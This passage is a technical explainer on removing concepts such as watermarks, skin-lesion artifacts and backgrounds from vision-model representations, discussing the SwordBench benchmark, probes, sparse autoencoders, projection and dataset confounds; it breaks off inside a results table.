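# Evaluating Concept Removal from Vision Model Representations with Linear and Sparse Methods

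## What it means to remove a concept from an image representation

In many computer vision systems, a large pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers, and a much smaller classifier turns those numbers into an answer, such as "husky" or "malignant". The list usually contains more information than the task requires. It can reflect the background, the lighting, a watermark, or a dermatologist's ruler beside a mole, and a classifier that depends on one of these makes mistakes when that detail changes. Concept removal is the attempt to edit the list so that it no longer contains information about one such detail, without retraining the network or the classifier.

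*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier on 50 photographs of cats, with and without the word "husky" laid over them in transparent lettering that leaves the animal plainly visible. The classifier was built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images paired with text. Its accuracy was 42 percentage points lower on the marked photographs, which means it classified 21 fewer correctly. This drop doesn't estimate how often watermarks mislead classifiers in ordinary use, because the researchers made the classifier more sensitive to text by overlaying images with the name of their own class during training. The test is useful because the two versions of each photograph differ only in the word, so the accuracy on the clean photographs gives a removal method a known target.

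The large network is the *backbone*, which is frozen here, meaning its weights do not change. The list of numbers is the *representation*, which has 768 entries for all three backbones in SwordBench. The small network on top, one or two layers deep, is the *downstream classifier*. The three backbones are CLIP, SigLIP, a Google model that also learned from images with text, and DINOv2, a Meta model that learned from images alone. The word "husky" lowers the SigLIP classifier's score by 16 points but does not lower the DINOv2 classifier's score. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 never learned to use lettering as a hint because it was trained without text.

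### Why a concept might be a direction

A representation with 768 entries is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Researchers usually assume that an image's point moves along a particular direction in this space when a watermark appears. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*. The direction is generally a mixture of all 768 axes, as there is no particular reason for one entry to stand for "watermark". The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

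Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write such a representation as the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + …, where W_i is a fixed vector for feature *i* and x_i is that feature's strength for a given input. The representation is linear in the strengths, which may themselves be highly nonlinear functions of the pixels. One reason they give to expect this format is that most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, which it could not do if the feature were represented nonlinearly.

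The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle spans two dimensions, so after one direction is removed, the points still differ along the other. Most of the survey's evidence, for and against, concerns language models, but one counterexample involves DINOv2, whose final layer seems to represent handwritten digits by closeness to central points rather than by direction.

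The weak version is hard to refute but uninformative, because a direction for one feature in one model is no evidence about other features or models. Results can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99% accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is definite only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Finding a watermark direction in CLIP therefore doesn't justify assuming that DINOv2 has a hair direction, which has to be tested separately.

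### Probes, support vector machines and sparse autoencoders

A *linear probe* is the simplest way to detect a concept in a representation. It multiplies each entry of the representation by a weight, adds up the results, and counts the concept as present when the total passes a threshold. Researchers train a probe by collecting representations of images with and without the concept (SwordBench normally uses 500 of each) and fitting the weights so that the totals separate the two groups, often with logistic regression. The threshold defines a flat boundary through the representation space, and the weights form a vector at right angles to it. That vector, scaled to length one, is the *concept direction*. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named it a *concept activation vector*, and some of their experiments used as few as 30 images for a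 concept. They noted that training on two random sets of images also produces a vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and kept only concepts whose measured effect stayed consistent.

When a linear boundary can separate two groups, many others usually can too. A linear *support vector machine* (SVM) chooses the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side. If the groups overlap, some examples can fall on the wrong side, with a penalty that the researcher sets. Examples far from the boundary do not affect its position. The concept direction is again the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Logistic regression and the SVM share an important limitation for concept removal. They are trained only to separate the groups, so the resulting vector may not match the one the backbone uses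 to represent the concept.

The sparse autoencoder is motivated by a different problem, the limited number of dimensions in a representation. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and images surely have more describable properties than that. But a high-dimensional space has room for vastly more directions that are *almost* at right angles. Using these to represent more features than the network has dimensions is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity (each feature absent 80% of the time), it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

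Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, so they interfere little. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same kind of toy network, notes that feature vectors have to overlap once the represented features outnumber the dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to large trained networks. If it does, subtracting one concept's direction will also remove a little of other concepts.

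A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network for separating the information packed into the representation. Its encoder computes a long list of activations from the representation and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining activation by a learned vector and adds the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring this sum close to the original representation. The SAEs in SwordBench have a dictionary of 32 × 768 = 24,576 such vectors and use at most 64 of them for any one image. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE feature*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the hypothesis behind this method, that a dense representation is a sparse combination of many more meaningful directions than it has dimensions. Training uses no concept labels, so a researcher still has to find out afterwards which features, if any, respond to watermarks.

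### Subtracting a direction

With a direction v of length one in hand, the standard removal is *orthogonal projection*. Compute how far the representation h extends along v, which is the dot product v·h, and subtract that much of v:

h̄ = h − (v·h) v

The result has no component along v, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

An invented example with two numbers per image shows how much depends on the choice of v. Suppose a watermark adds (1, 0) to the representation and pointed ears add (0.6, 0.8), so that the two vectors overlap, as they would under superposition. An image with both has the representation (1.6, 0.8). One candidate for v is the vector that the watermark adds, (1, 0). The other is the direction of an ideal watermark detector, which pointed ears do not affect. This direction must be perpendicular to the ears vector, which gives (0.8, −0.6). For the image with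 both, the detector's score is 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) from the representation leaves (0.96, 1.28).

| Image | Original | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Ears only | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Watermark only | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.36, 0.48) |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | (0.96, 1.28) |

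Removing (1, 0) makes the marked and unmarked images identical, but it also shortens the trace of the ears from 1 to 0.8. Removing the detector's direction leaves every unmarked image unchanged, but the watermark still has an effect, which now looks like an extra 0.6 of pointed ears. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws the same distinction between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that detects it, using "cat" and "happy" as examples.

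### Three questions about a removal

After subtracting a direction, we can ask whether the concept is still recoverable from what remains, whether the other information is intact, and whether the downstream predictions recover. People tend to conflate these questions, but the table shows that the first two can have different answers. In the last column, the ears-only image is perfectly intact, but the watermark is still partly recoverable. If the four kinds of image are equally common, a watermarked image lies further along the remaining line than an unmarked one in three out of four comparisons. In the column before it, the subtraction has made the watermark unrecoverable but has also damaged the information about the ears.

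To test whether a concept is still recoverable after a projection, a new probe has to be trained on the edited representations. Scoring the images along v again is uninformative, because the projection sets every image's score along v to exactly zero. None of the metrics in SwordBench uses a probe trained after the edit. Its detection score is the AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher along the direction than a random image without it (0.5 is chance). Zaigrajew and colleagues compute the AUC before removing the concept, so a high value shows that the direction detects the concept well, but not whether the removal worked.

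How well a direction detects an attribute is also a poor guide to how much damage removing it does. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the SVM directions for CLIP reach an average AUC of 0.90. The difference-in-means directions, which run from the average face without an attribute to the average face with it, reach 0.85. But removing the SVM directions lowers accuracy on faces that lack the attribute by 0.2 points, while removing the difference-in-means directions lowers it by 17.6. The classifier's task is to tell men from women, and many of the attributes, such as moustaches, almost always occur in only one sex, so a difference between averages probably contains much of the distinction the classifier needs.

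The watermarked cats are the clearest example of a direction that detects a concept well but whose removal fails to recover most of the lost accuracy. With CLIP, and with training pairs drawn from all ten classes in the experiment, the SVM direction separates marked from clean images with an AUC of 0.99. Removing it does no measurable harm to clean cats, but 83% of the lost accuracy is not recovered, roughly 17 of the 21 photographs. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which takes the main axis of the differences between paired images, yields a direction with an AUC of only 0.83, but removing it restores the accuracy completely. Ranking the two directions by AUC would therefore have put the less effective one first. LAT does not work in every setting, however. When the researchers broke up the pairs, it gave worse results than no removal at all.

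A classifier's predictions can also recover while the concept remains readable, because the classifier need not use everything a new probe could find. Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. If the goal is to label cats correctly, a remaining trace of the watermark is acceptable as long as the classifier's answers do not depend on it. But if the goal is to remove a sensitive attribute before sharing the representations with third parties, no readable trace should remain, because a recipient may train a different classifier that uses it.

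### Origins and vocabulary

Concept activation vectors began as a tool for explanation. To test, for example, whether an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes, Kim and colleagues shifted the network's activations slightly in the "striped" direction and reported the share of zebra images whose score went up. They noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that are far from orthogonal, and regarded this as natural and even useful for fine comparisons. This overlap becomes a problem only when someone subtracts the vectors to remove a concept.

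The theory of concept removal was developed mostly for language models. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) repeats the projection until a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept, because a single projection often fails to eliminate it. R-LACE (2022) reformulated the problem as a game between an eraser and a linear classifier, and LEACE (2023) provided a closed-form solution. SwordBench (May 2026) returned to image representations. It compares sixteen ways of finding a concept's direction and applies the same single projection to each, so that differences in the results come from the direction rather than the removal method.

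That projection has several names in the literature. Papers on language models call it "steering", a broader term for adding a multiple α of v to the representation, with a positive α to strengthen a concept and a negative one to weaken it. Projection is the special case in which α equals −(v·h), so α differs from image to image. Vision papers tend to call it "bias removal", which describes the purpose. It is also called "erasure", though a single projection may well not erase the concept.

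## Choosing images, labels and a place to intervene

The watermark test works because every marked photograph has a clean copy. Most image collections have no such copies, and some have worse problems, such as wrong labels or concepts that almost never appear without the thing the classifier is supposed to recognise. The conclusions a removal experiment can support therefore depend heavily on choices made before computing any concept direction. SwordBench is a useful example because Zaigrajew and colleagues document most of these choices, including some that turned out badly.

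### Where to edit

All three backbones are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and update the vectors layer by layer. They then produce one vector for the whole image, either by averaging the patch vectors or by using an extra vector that has gathered information from the patches. Zaigrajew and colleagues edit only this final vector, just before it enters the downstream classifier.

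In a language model, information about a concept is spread over the vectors of many words, so a researcher has to pick a word position and a layer. If the edit fails, the researcher can't easily tell whether the direction or the location was wrong. Editing an intermediate layer can also trigger the Hydra effect, in which later layers partly compensate for the change. After the final layer, only the small classifier remains, so differences between directions are easier to interpret. Editing there also saves computation, because the backbone processes each image only once and every direction can then be fitted and tested on the stored vectors.

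The models are CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 and SigLIP ViT-B/16, where L and B stand for "large" and "base" and the number is the patch width in pixels. Zaigrajew and colleagues picked these versions because their representations have the same length, which let them use one size of sparse autoencoder for all three. But CLIP is a bigger network than the other two, so a difference between CLIP and DINOv2 may come from size as well as training. The SigLIP weights come from its successor, SigLIP 2, which matters when comparing the results with older work.

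The benchmark does not test concept removal at any earlier layer. A watermark might be easier to remove there, while its trace is still in the few patches it covers, or harder, because later layers could restore it. Systems that locate objects or write captions often use the patch vectors directly, in which case editing the summary vector does not affect them. Zaigrajew and colleagues mostly leave editing several layers and removing several concepts at once to future work.

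### Photographs with labels

SwordBench uses six sources of images. Only the last two provide *counterfactual pairs*, which are versions of the same image with and without the concept.

| Collection | Classifier's task | Concepts to remove | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Man or woman | 39 facial attributes | No |
| ISIC | Malignant or benign lesion | Dark corners, hair, gel bubbles, rulers | No |
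| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land, water | No |
| CounterAnimal | Which animal | Backgrounds such as water, snow or sky | No |
| ImageNet-W | Ten kinds of object | An overlaid word | Yes |
| ImageNet-C | The same ten kinds | Visual noise, blur | Yes |

Each of CelebA's roughly 200,000 face images has 40 yes-or-no labels. The dataset has no predefined task, so researchers commonly make predicting the label "male" the task and treat the other 39 labels as concepts.

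The skin images come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Their artifact labels come from *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), for which Bissoto, Valle and Avila checked 2,594 images by hand for seven artifacts. They did this because an earlier result had shown that networks could still classify lesions far better than chance when a black box hid the lesion and at least 70% of the image. Rulers, ink and hair seemed the most likely explanation, but they correlated only modestly with malignancy. The networks may combine many weak clues, but Bissoto and colleagues thought it more probable that they use features nobody can see well enough to label, such as small differences between cameras. If so, removing every labelled artifact would leave much of the bias in place.

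The version in SwordBench has an eighth label, "vasc", but only four of the eight concepts occur in at least 500 training images: hair (1,192), gel bubbles (975), rulers (741) and dark corners (609). Unfortunately, this threshold excludes surgical ink (120 images), one of the artifacts that earlier work had shown to affect melanoma classifiers.

A natural test set also tends to give high scores for the behaviour that removal should correct. If rulers accompany malignant lesions in both training and test images, a classifier that relies on rulers will score well, and removing the ruler information will appear to damage it. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built "trap sets", which reverse the correlation between training and test. In the one that SwordBench uses, rulers appear in 81% of malignant and 31% of benign training images, but in 8% of malignant and 86% of benign test images. A classifier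 that relies on rulers will score poorly on these test images, so a good removal can improve its score.

*Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes another way to strengthen a bias in real photographs. It removes images of benign lesions with surgical markings from the training data and duplicates images of malignant lesions with markings, randomly altering each copy. The number of copies sets the strength of the bias. Unlike overlays, these markings are real ink, but the copies add no new patients.

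Waterbirds and CounterAnimal also change the correlation from training to test. CelebA's test faces have much the same mix of attributes as its training faces, so it can reveal harm from a removal but gives little opportunity to observe a benefit.

### Concepts that come together

Of CelebA's 6,642 training images with a moustache, all but about three (99.96%) are also labelled "male", compared with only 41.9% of training images overall. SwordBench fits a moustache direction on 500 images with moustaches and 500 random images without. At these rates, the first group will be almost entirely men and the second about 60% women. A direction that detected only sex, not moustaches, would rank a moustached face above a random face without one whenever the other face was a woman's, and half the time when it was a man's, giving an AUC of about 0.80.

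However, a high co-occurrence rate is a warning only if it is well above the second attribute's rate in the whole collection. Of the training faces labelled "mouth slightly open", 86.8% are also labelled "no beard", but so are 83.4% of all training faces. By this standard, open mouths are hardly a problem, though moustaches are a severe one.

A simple remedy is to hold the confounding attribute fixed, for example by comparing men with moustaches to men without them. Zaigrajew and colleagues do this for Waterbirds but draw CelebA's negative examples at random. This sampling partly causes the large losses that some directions produce on CelebA.

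The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds on water, and 98% of the images with a land background show a landbird. Random sampling therefore gave directions that tracked the type of bird instead of the background. Zaigrajew and colleagues switched to comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water to find the land direction, and waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land to find the water direction.

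This fixes the confusion but leaves too few images, because the training set has only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, far short of 500. Waterbirds also has a problem that sampling can't fix. Every background is either land or water, so the two concepts are opposites, and we learn little from measuring how much their directions overlap. The benchmark puts Waterbirds in an appendix as low-quality data.

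In CounterAnimal, backgrounds are completely confounded with animals. Its wildlife photographs show animals against either a common background (a polar bear on snow) or an uncommon one (a polar bear on grass). Zaigrajew and colleagues train on the common-background photographs, test on the others, and merge similar backgrounds into broad groups, which leaves each animal with exactly one background in the training data. Only vultures and bulbuls appear with "sky", so no method can tell a sky direction from a vulture-or-bulbul direction. The validation images do not expose the problem because they also come from the common-background photographs. With CLIP, the SVM directions reach an average AUC of 1.00, but directions that recognise the animals would be expected to do the same. "Snow" also includes plain white backgrounds, which is presumably why the centipede is in that group.

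Backgrounds may also explain little of the lower accuracy on uncommon photographs. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested a smaller CLIP model on CounterAnimal. They hid groups of similar patches one at a time, measured how much each group mattered to the prediction, and checked whether the important patches lay on the animal or behind it. The model misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, yet the proportion they could attribute to the background was nearly the same, 6.23% against 7.26%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, and differences in pose between the two sets also contributed. The exact figures depend on the attribution method, but if they are roughly right, even removing the background perfectly would close only a small part of the gap.

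### Making the pairs

There are no photographs of the same lesion in the same light both with and without a ruler. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore use only images they can alter themselves to test whether predictions recover, and use the natural collections to evaluate detection and side effects.

The watermark experiments use ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: tractor, goldfish, cat, husky, banana, pizza, plane, ball, church and iPod. Each class has 1,170 training, 130 validation and 50 test photographs, and a program adds the words on the fly. The reported combinations, "husky" on cats and "church" on goldfish, were chosen because they do the most harm, so other combinations may do much less. Adding "church" to goldfish photographs lowers accuracy by 24 points with CLIP and 12 with SigLIP.

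Text is a reasonable choice of target for CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) inspected CLIP's internal components and found more than 220 failure cases, and text inside images was one of the four recurring types. But the overlay comes in a single style. *MiMu* (2025) uses two others, copyright wording and web addresses. These do not name an object, so they can mislead a classifier only if it has learned to associate them with a class. A removal that works for "husky" may therefore not work for them.

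*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) applies the same method to chest X-rays, giving each of five labels its own symbol. It uses two versions of the test set, one with the symbol on X-rays that have the condition and one with it on X-rays that do not. A model that relies on the symbol should do very well on the first version and very badly on the second. ImageNet-W has a similar structure, since the classifier trains on images marked with their own class name and is then tested on cats marked "husky".

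ImageNet-C uses corruption of the whole image in place of the word, with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. SwordBench uses level 4 because level 5 often hides the object. According to the dataset description, SwordBench selected shot noise and Gaussian noise because only these two lowered accuracy consistently across backbones, but its results cover shot noise and glass blur.

More importantly, unlike the watermarks, noise and blur destroy detail. The lettering leaves the cat visible, so the representation probably still contains the information needed for the right answer. A blurred image may have lost that information, and subtracting a "blur" direction cannot restore it. The clean copy provides a target in both cases, but the watermark is the only case where there is good reason to think an edit can reach it.

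Image generators can produce image pairs for concepts that a simple overlay cannot imitate. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 different settings, from beaches to living rooms. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no change for some classes and drops of more than 50 points for others. The average drop is surprisingly large given the small role they found for backgrounds in CounterAnimal. The new settings may be stranger than CounterAnimal's. The editor may also have altered the objects, in which case the pairs differ in more than the concept.

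Edits cover only the concepts someone thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing a test on known shortcuts does not show that a model now uses meaningful features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and cites the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which suppressing one shortcut makes a model rely more on another. In most of SwordBench, the classifier stays fixed during removal, so it cannot learn a new shortcut. The exception is CounterAnimal, where researchers retrain the classifier on edited representations.

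### Sampling, splits and pairing

Using 500 images with the concept and 500 without it balances the classes even when the concept is rare. This balances only the concept itself, as the moustache example shows. It also leaves few images relative to the number of dimensions. A flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 768 dimensions perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the images used for fitting is therefore not evidence that the concept is in the representation.

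SwordBench normally fits directions on training images, scores detection on validation images, and measures the effect of removal on test images. On ISIC, the validation images turned out to be a subset of the training images, so Zaigrajew and colleagues scored detection on the test images instead. They also found that the five trap sets, which were supposed to differ in strength, had similar biases and shared many images, so they kept only the first. Averaging over all five would have looked like five separate experiments but added little evidence.

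On ImageNet-W, fitting the direction also requires choosing which marked and clean images to compare. The researchers tried three arrangements. The table gives the share of the lost accuracy that remained after removal, for CLIP and "husky" on cats, with a margin of two standard errors over five runs. Zero means full recovery, and anything above 100% is worse than no removal.

| Images used to fit the direction | SVM | Difference-in-means | LAT |
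|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only, each with and without the word | 57% ± 36 | 41% ± 6 | 6% ± 2 |
| All ten classes, each with and without the word | 83% ± 12 | 40% ± 9 | 0% ± 0 |
| All ten classes, the word on different images | 63% ± 16 | 36% ± 13 | 130% ± 39 |

Pairing hardly matters for difference-in-means, which averages 500 images on each side, so the objects they show mostly cancel out whether or not they match. LAT depends on pairing entirely because it uses the difference between the two images in each pair. That difference is the word when both images are copies of one photograph, but the word is only a small part of it when one shows a tractor and the other a goldfish. The SVM seems to do somewhat better when given only cat images, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

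The unpaired arrangement is the closest to ordinary data, where no clean copies exist. LAT looks like the best choice from the first two rows alone, but it performs poorly on real photographs. On CelebA, where it has to pair faces at random, its average AUC with CLIP is 0.63.

### Checks before fitting a direction

An evaluation should first confirm that the concept lowers the model's accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues leave DINOv2 out of their watermark results because neither word lowers its accuracy. Without an initial loss, computing the share of the loss that remains would mean dividing by zero. Waterbirds passes this check with CLIP, which classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 70.1% on land in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). The check has to be repeated for each backbone and each class, since a concept that misleads one model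 may be harmless to another.

Someone should then check the images against their labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues had planned to include MetaShift, a collection that groups photographs by what appears together in them, such as a cat with a sofa. When they looked through its cat and dog photographs, they found some that lacked the animal, the object or both, so they dropped it. This check can be quick, because if 100 randomly chosen images all have correct labels, the true error rate is probably below 3%.

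Copies of an image across splits are also easy to search for, because the representations have already been computed. We can find the nearest training image to each test image and inspect the closest matches. If the dataset includes edited images, both versions of a photograph belong in the same split.

Checking for co-occurrence requires a table of every concept against every other label, including the task label, along with the overall rates. When a concept nearly coincides with another label, the AUC of a detector for that label is a better baseline than 0.5. If a cell in the table is empty, as it is for vultures without sky, no method can separate the two using that data.

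Finally, one should count the images behind each planned result. The ISIC test set has 772 images, but only 230 without a ruler, so one changed prediction among them shifts the measured damage from removing "ruler" by 0.4 points. SigLIP's 12-point drop on goldfish comes from six photographs, so each one recovered reverses a sixth of the effect.

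## Finding the concept with linear methods

SwordBench includes nine linear methods for turning two groups of representations, one from images with the concept and one from images without it, into a single vector. In the table, h is a representation and y is its label (1 with the concept, 0 without). The average representation is m₁ for images with the concept, m₀ for images without it, and m for both groups together. The last column gives the average time per concept for CLIP on CounterAnimal, using representations that the backbone had already computed.

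| Method | Direction, before scaling to length one | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | m₁ − m₀ | 0.00 |
| Difference-in-medians | the same, with medians for averages | 0.01 |
| FastCAV | average of h − m over images with the concept | 0.00 |
| Pattern-based | Cov(h, y) / Var(y) | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | weights of the fitted classifier | 1.2 |
| Linear SVM | weights of the widest-margin classifier | 1.4 |
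| PCA | axis along which h varies most | 0.08 |
| LAT | axis along which scaled pair differences vary most | 0.05 |
| AurA | entry j is 2(AUC_j − 0.5), or 0 if AUC_j is at most 0.5 | 0.90 |

These times matter only when someone needs thousands of directions, for example one for every combination of concept, layer and training stage.

### Averages

Difference-in-means has nothing to tune. Anything that varies independently of the concept, such as pose or lighting, has about the same average in both groups and cancels out. Difference-in-medians uses the median of each entry instead, so a few unusual images have less influence. On CelebA and ISIC, switching from means to medians changes the average AUC by at most 0.01.

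FastCAV and the pattern-based direction have different formulas but give the same vector as difference-in-means. To see this, let p be the share of images with the concept, so that the overall average is m = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀. For FastCAV,

m₁ − m = (1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

and for the pattern-based direction,

Cov(h, y) = p m₁ − p m = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), and Var(y) = p(1 − p), so Cov(h, y)/Var(y) = m₁ − m₀.

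With balanced groups, p is 0.5 and the FastCAV vector is half as long as m₁ − m₀, but scaling both to length one removes this difference. Zaigrajew and colleagues assume balanced groups in their derivation for FastCAV, but the direction is the same for any p between 0 and 1. The labels do have to be binary. With graded labels, such as how much of the image a watermark covers, the pattern-based formula would still apply, but the other two would need a cut-off.

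Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed the equivalence when the three methods kept producing similar scores. The methods' vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 in every experiment, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to numerical error. The sparse-autoencoder versions of difference-in-means and FastCAV are equivalent by the same algebra, so only thirteen of the benchmark's sixteen methods are distinct. Similar scores from equivalent methods are therefore not independent evidence.

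Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues introduced FastCAV in *FastCAV* (2025) as a faster alternative to SVM directions. They used the time it saved to follow concepts through the layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, as it trained. Difference-in-means, by the definition above, would have given them the same directions just as quickly.

### Trained classifiers

Logistic regression and the linear SVM both fit weights w and a constant b to make the score s = w·h + b positive for images with the concept and negative for the rest. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and finds the weights that make the observed labels most likely. The SVM gives each image a loss of max(0, 1 − ts), where t is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest. The loss is zero when the score has the correct sign and |s| is at least 1.

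Both methods also penalise large weights. To set the strength of the penalty, Zaigrajew and colleagues try 20 values for each concept, keep the one with the highest AUC on held-out training images, and refit on the whole training sample. This search probably accounts for most of the extra second in the table.

The penalty also affects the vector's direction. With balanced groups, a very strong penalty aligns both classifiers' directions with the difference-in-means vector, while a weaker one lets them shift towards whatever best separates the groups. Choosing the penalty strength by AUC therefore favours detection, which may not be the best criterion if the aim is to subtract the vector.

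### Axes of variation, and one entry at a time

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which the representations vary most, without using the labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues apply it either to images with and without the concept together or only to those with it, and report the better result. PCA can find the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation. This is plausible for noise and blur, which alter the whole image, and PCA separates corrupted from clean images with an AUC of 1.00 for CLIP. Attributes such as earrings account for little of the variation among celebrity faces, and the average AUC for CLIP on CelebA is 0.75.

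LAT pairs each image that has the concept with one that lacks it, subtracts their representations, scales each difference to length one, and takes the first principal component of the results. On CelebA, having to pair faces at random hurts its performance.

LAT's poor results on faces may have a second cause. PCA normally begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. Here every input is the vector from an image without the concept to one with it, so the average is roughly the difference-in-means direction, and subtracting it would discard the most useful part of the inputs. Zaigrajew and colleagues do not specify whether their version of LAT includes this step.

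PCA and LAT find an axis, but the sign of the vector is arbitrary. Reversing the vector changes an AUC of 0.7 to 0.3 but does not affect projection, which subtracts the same component either way.

Suau and colleagues (2024) developed AurA to reduce toxic output from language models. It treats each of the 768 entries as a separate detector. An entry with an AUC of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one at chance gets 0. Entries whose values fall when the concept appears also get 0, so AurA ignores part of the signal. It also relies on individual entries being meaningful, which the linear representation hypothesis gives no reason to expect. Still, it detects concepts about as well as difference-in-means, and Zaigrajew and colleagues consider it the best of the methods that do not train a classifier.

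### Detecting a concept and describing it

A good detector can put a lot of weight on measurements unrelated to the concept. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, gives an example in which one measurement is the quantity of interest minus some noise and the other is the noise alone. Their sum is exactly the quantity, so the best predictor weights them equally, even though the second is unrelated to the quantity and only cancels the noise in the first.

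Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues described this problem for brain imaging in 2014. Their remedy is to multiply the detector's weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the measurements vary together. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies this remedy to the weights of SVMs trained on brain scans.

The remedy also works on the invented watermark example, where the watermark adds (1, 0), pointed ears add (0.6, 0.8), and the ideal detector is (0.8, −0.6). If the four kinds of image are equally common, the covariance matrix has the rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16). Multiplying it by the detector gives

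(0.34 × 0.8 − 0.12 × 0.6, 0.12 × 0.8 − 0.16 × 0.6) = (0.2, 0)

which points exactly along the vector that the watermark adds. Difference-in-means gets there without training a detector. The average is (1.3, 0.4) with the watermark and (0.3, 0.4) without it, so the difference is (1, 0).

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies this argument to concept directions. It calls a classifier's weights a *filter* and the vector that describes the concept's effect a *pattern*, hence the name of the pattern-based direction. One of its proofs concerns scale. Multiplying one entry of every representation by 1,000 makes the concept's effect on that entry 1,000 times larger, but makes the weight that unpenalised logistic regression gives it 1,000 times smaller. Putting all entries on a common scale before training reduces the problem. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe doing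 this for their nonlinear SVM but not for the linear one.

To test the directions against a known answer, Pahde and colleagues trained networks on images with artificial concepts. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion collection, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They then computed each image's activations with and without the concept, and took the change as the true direction. The pattern-based direction was closer to this change than the SVM direction on all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. The SVM direction was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

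This test somewhat favours averages, because the average of the paired changes is itself a difference between two averages. The result also depends on how the concept occurs in the data. The proof that noise leaves the pattern-based direction unchanged assumes that the noise is independent of the concept, which is often untrue in collections of real photographs.

If pointed ears appear in 80% of the watermarked images and 20% of the others, the difference-in-means vector is (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48), which includes part of the ear direction. The SVM direction is still (0.8, −0.6), because the data contain the same four points and the widest margin between them is unchanged. So although difference-in-means describes a concept best in a controlled experiment, on CelebA its vector for moustaches can also pick up other features of male faces, because the two occur together. The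 SVM can correct for this if the data contain enough exceptions to the correlation, but subtracting its direction would still leave part of the watermark's effect in place.

### How well the directions detect concepts

The table gives the average AUC over 39 attributes on CelebA and over four artifacts on ISIC. FastCAV and the pattern-based direction have the same scores as difference-in-means. The last two rows are nonlinear probes, and Zaigrajew and colleagues report an ISIC average for these only with DINOv2.

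| Method | CelebA, CLIP | CelebA, DINOv2 | CelebA, SigLIP | ISIC, CLIP | ISIC, DINOv2 | ISIC, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | .90 | .88 | .91 | .90 | .91 | .89 |
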